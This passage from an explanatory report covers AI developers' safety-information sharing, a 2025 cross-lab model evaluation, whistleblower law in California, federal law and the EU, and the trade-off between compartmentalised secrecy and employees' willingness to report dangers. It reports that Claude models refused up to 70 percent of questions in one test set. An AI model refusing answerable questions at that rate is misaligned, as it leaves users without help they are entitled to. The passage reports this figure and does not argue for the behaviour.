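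The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which AI developers exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, its members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The companies decide what to disclose to one another, so the agreement doesn't give individual researchers the right to send documents to colleagues at other companies. An unreleased architecture doesn't fit easily into the agreement's categories either. A promise among competitors not to build something could raise questions under competition law, which is another reason to involve lawyers before engineers exchange information.

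OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 that two competitors can test each other's models without exchanging training methods. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

In the exchange, Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one set of tests for false answers, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Neither company needed the other's weights or training recipes to run the tests. The tests covered models that customers could already use, so they could not have revealed problems in a design still in development.

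### Who may report to the authorities

An employee who thinks a developer is hiding a danger can also report it to the government. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to anyone who raises concerns in good faith. Staff can use an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI acknowledges their right to report to agencies including the US Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, compared frontier developers' policies and called OpenAI's the most comprehensive of those published. It found no published policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

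California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety frameworks, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

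That list of recipients doesn't include METR or journalists, so SB 53 would probably not protect messages to Greenblatt, even if they described a grave danger. But if Korbak's warnings to his managers met the law's threshold, and he could show that they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would then need to produce evidence of the breach of trust, which it has so far declined to describe.

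Federal law makes a similar distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued OpenAI, gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A researcher could give the attorney general an entire training recipe on those terms, but would need permission to give METR any of it.

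European rules allow more disclosure. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. A disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it reveals a trade secret. But these protections operate through the laws of EU countries, so it is uncertain whether they would help an employee dismissed in San Francisco.

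Regulators may need such reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and alleged that the company had obstructed his inquiries. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has investigated extensively and openly and will work constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. An employee who knew what was redacted could lawfully tell Bonta if the conditions of SB 53 were met.

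### Secrecy and the willingness to report

Private channels can be a security risk even if the three researchers did nothing wrong. An algorithmic insight can fit in a text message, and a security team that finds a deleted conversation cannot tell whether it was a careful safety discussion or a leak. If each researcher may decide which secrets are safe to share, and with whom, a competitor or spy can pose as a concerned colleague to obtain them. An employee may also misjudge what is sensitive. For example, a proposal to avoid a certain design could reveal that the company is considering it, even with the obvious secrets removed.

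The researchers respond that staff could not tell where the limits were. According to their letter, OpenAI was writing its policies for the Hugging Face inquiry while the inquiry was under way. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has published a count of the reports staff made before and after October. His account is still plausible, because people who see colleagues lose their jobs for reasons nobody has written down tend to avoid anything similar, even if it is allowed.

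Strict compartments make such fear more harmful because fewer employees know about any given fault. Suppose each employee who knows about a dangerous fault decides independently whether to report it. The chance that at least one does follows the same formula as the chance of a leak among several suppliers. If 20 people know and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting the fault, at least one of them almost certainly will.

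| Employees who know | Each has a 20% chance of reporting | Each has a 5% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 | 49% | 14% |

Compartments also reduce leaks. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, cutting the group from 20 people to three lowers the chance of a leak from 18 percent to 3 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is not quite true because fear spreads among colleagues. But a developer that tells only three people about a risky design depends heavily on those three being willing to speak.

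OpenAI can reasonably ban Signal for work with evaluators if it provides a quick, approved alternative and writes down who may use it. Staff can explain log files to METR over a channel that the company can read, but such a channel is a poor way to report that a manager is hiding a problem from METR.

In October, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. The interviews could take place in the developer's offices, with evaluators already under contract to keep information confidential, so nobody would need to put confidential information on a personal phone. An employee could still reveal more than necessary, and the company would know less about what the evaluator had heard. Even so, the interviews would be less risky than an unrecorded exchange on Signal, and they would let an employee raise a concern without telling OpenAI first.
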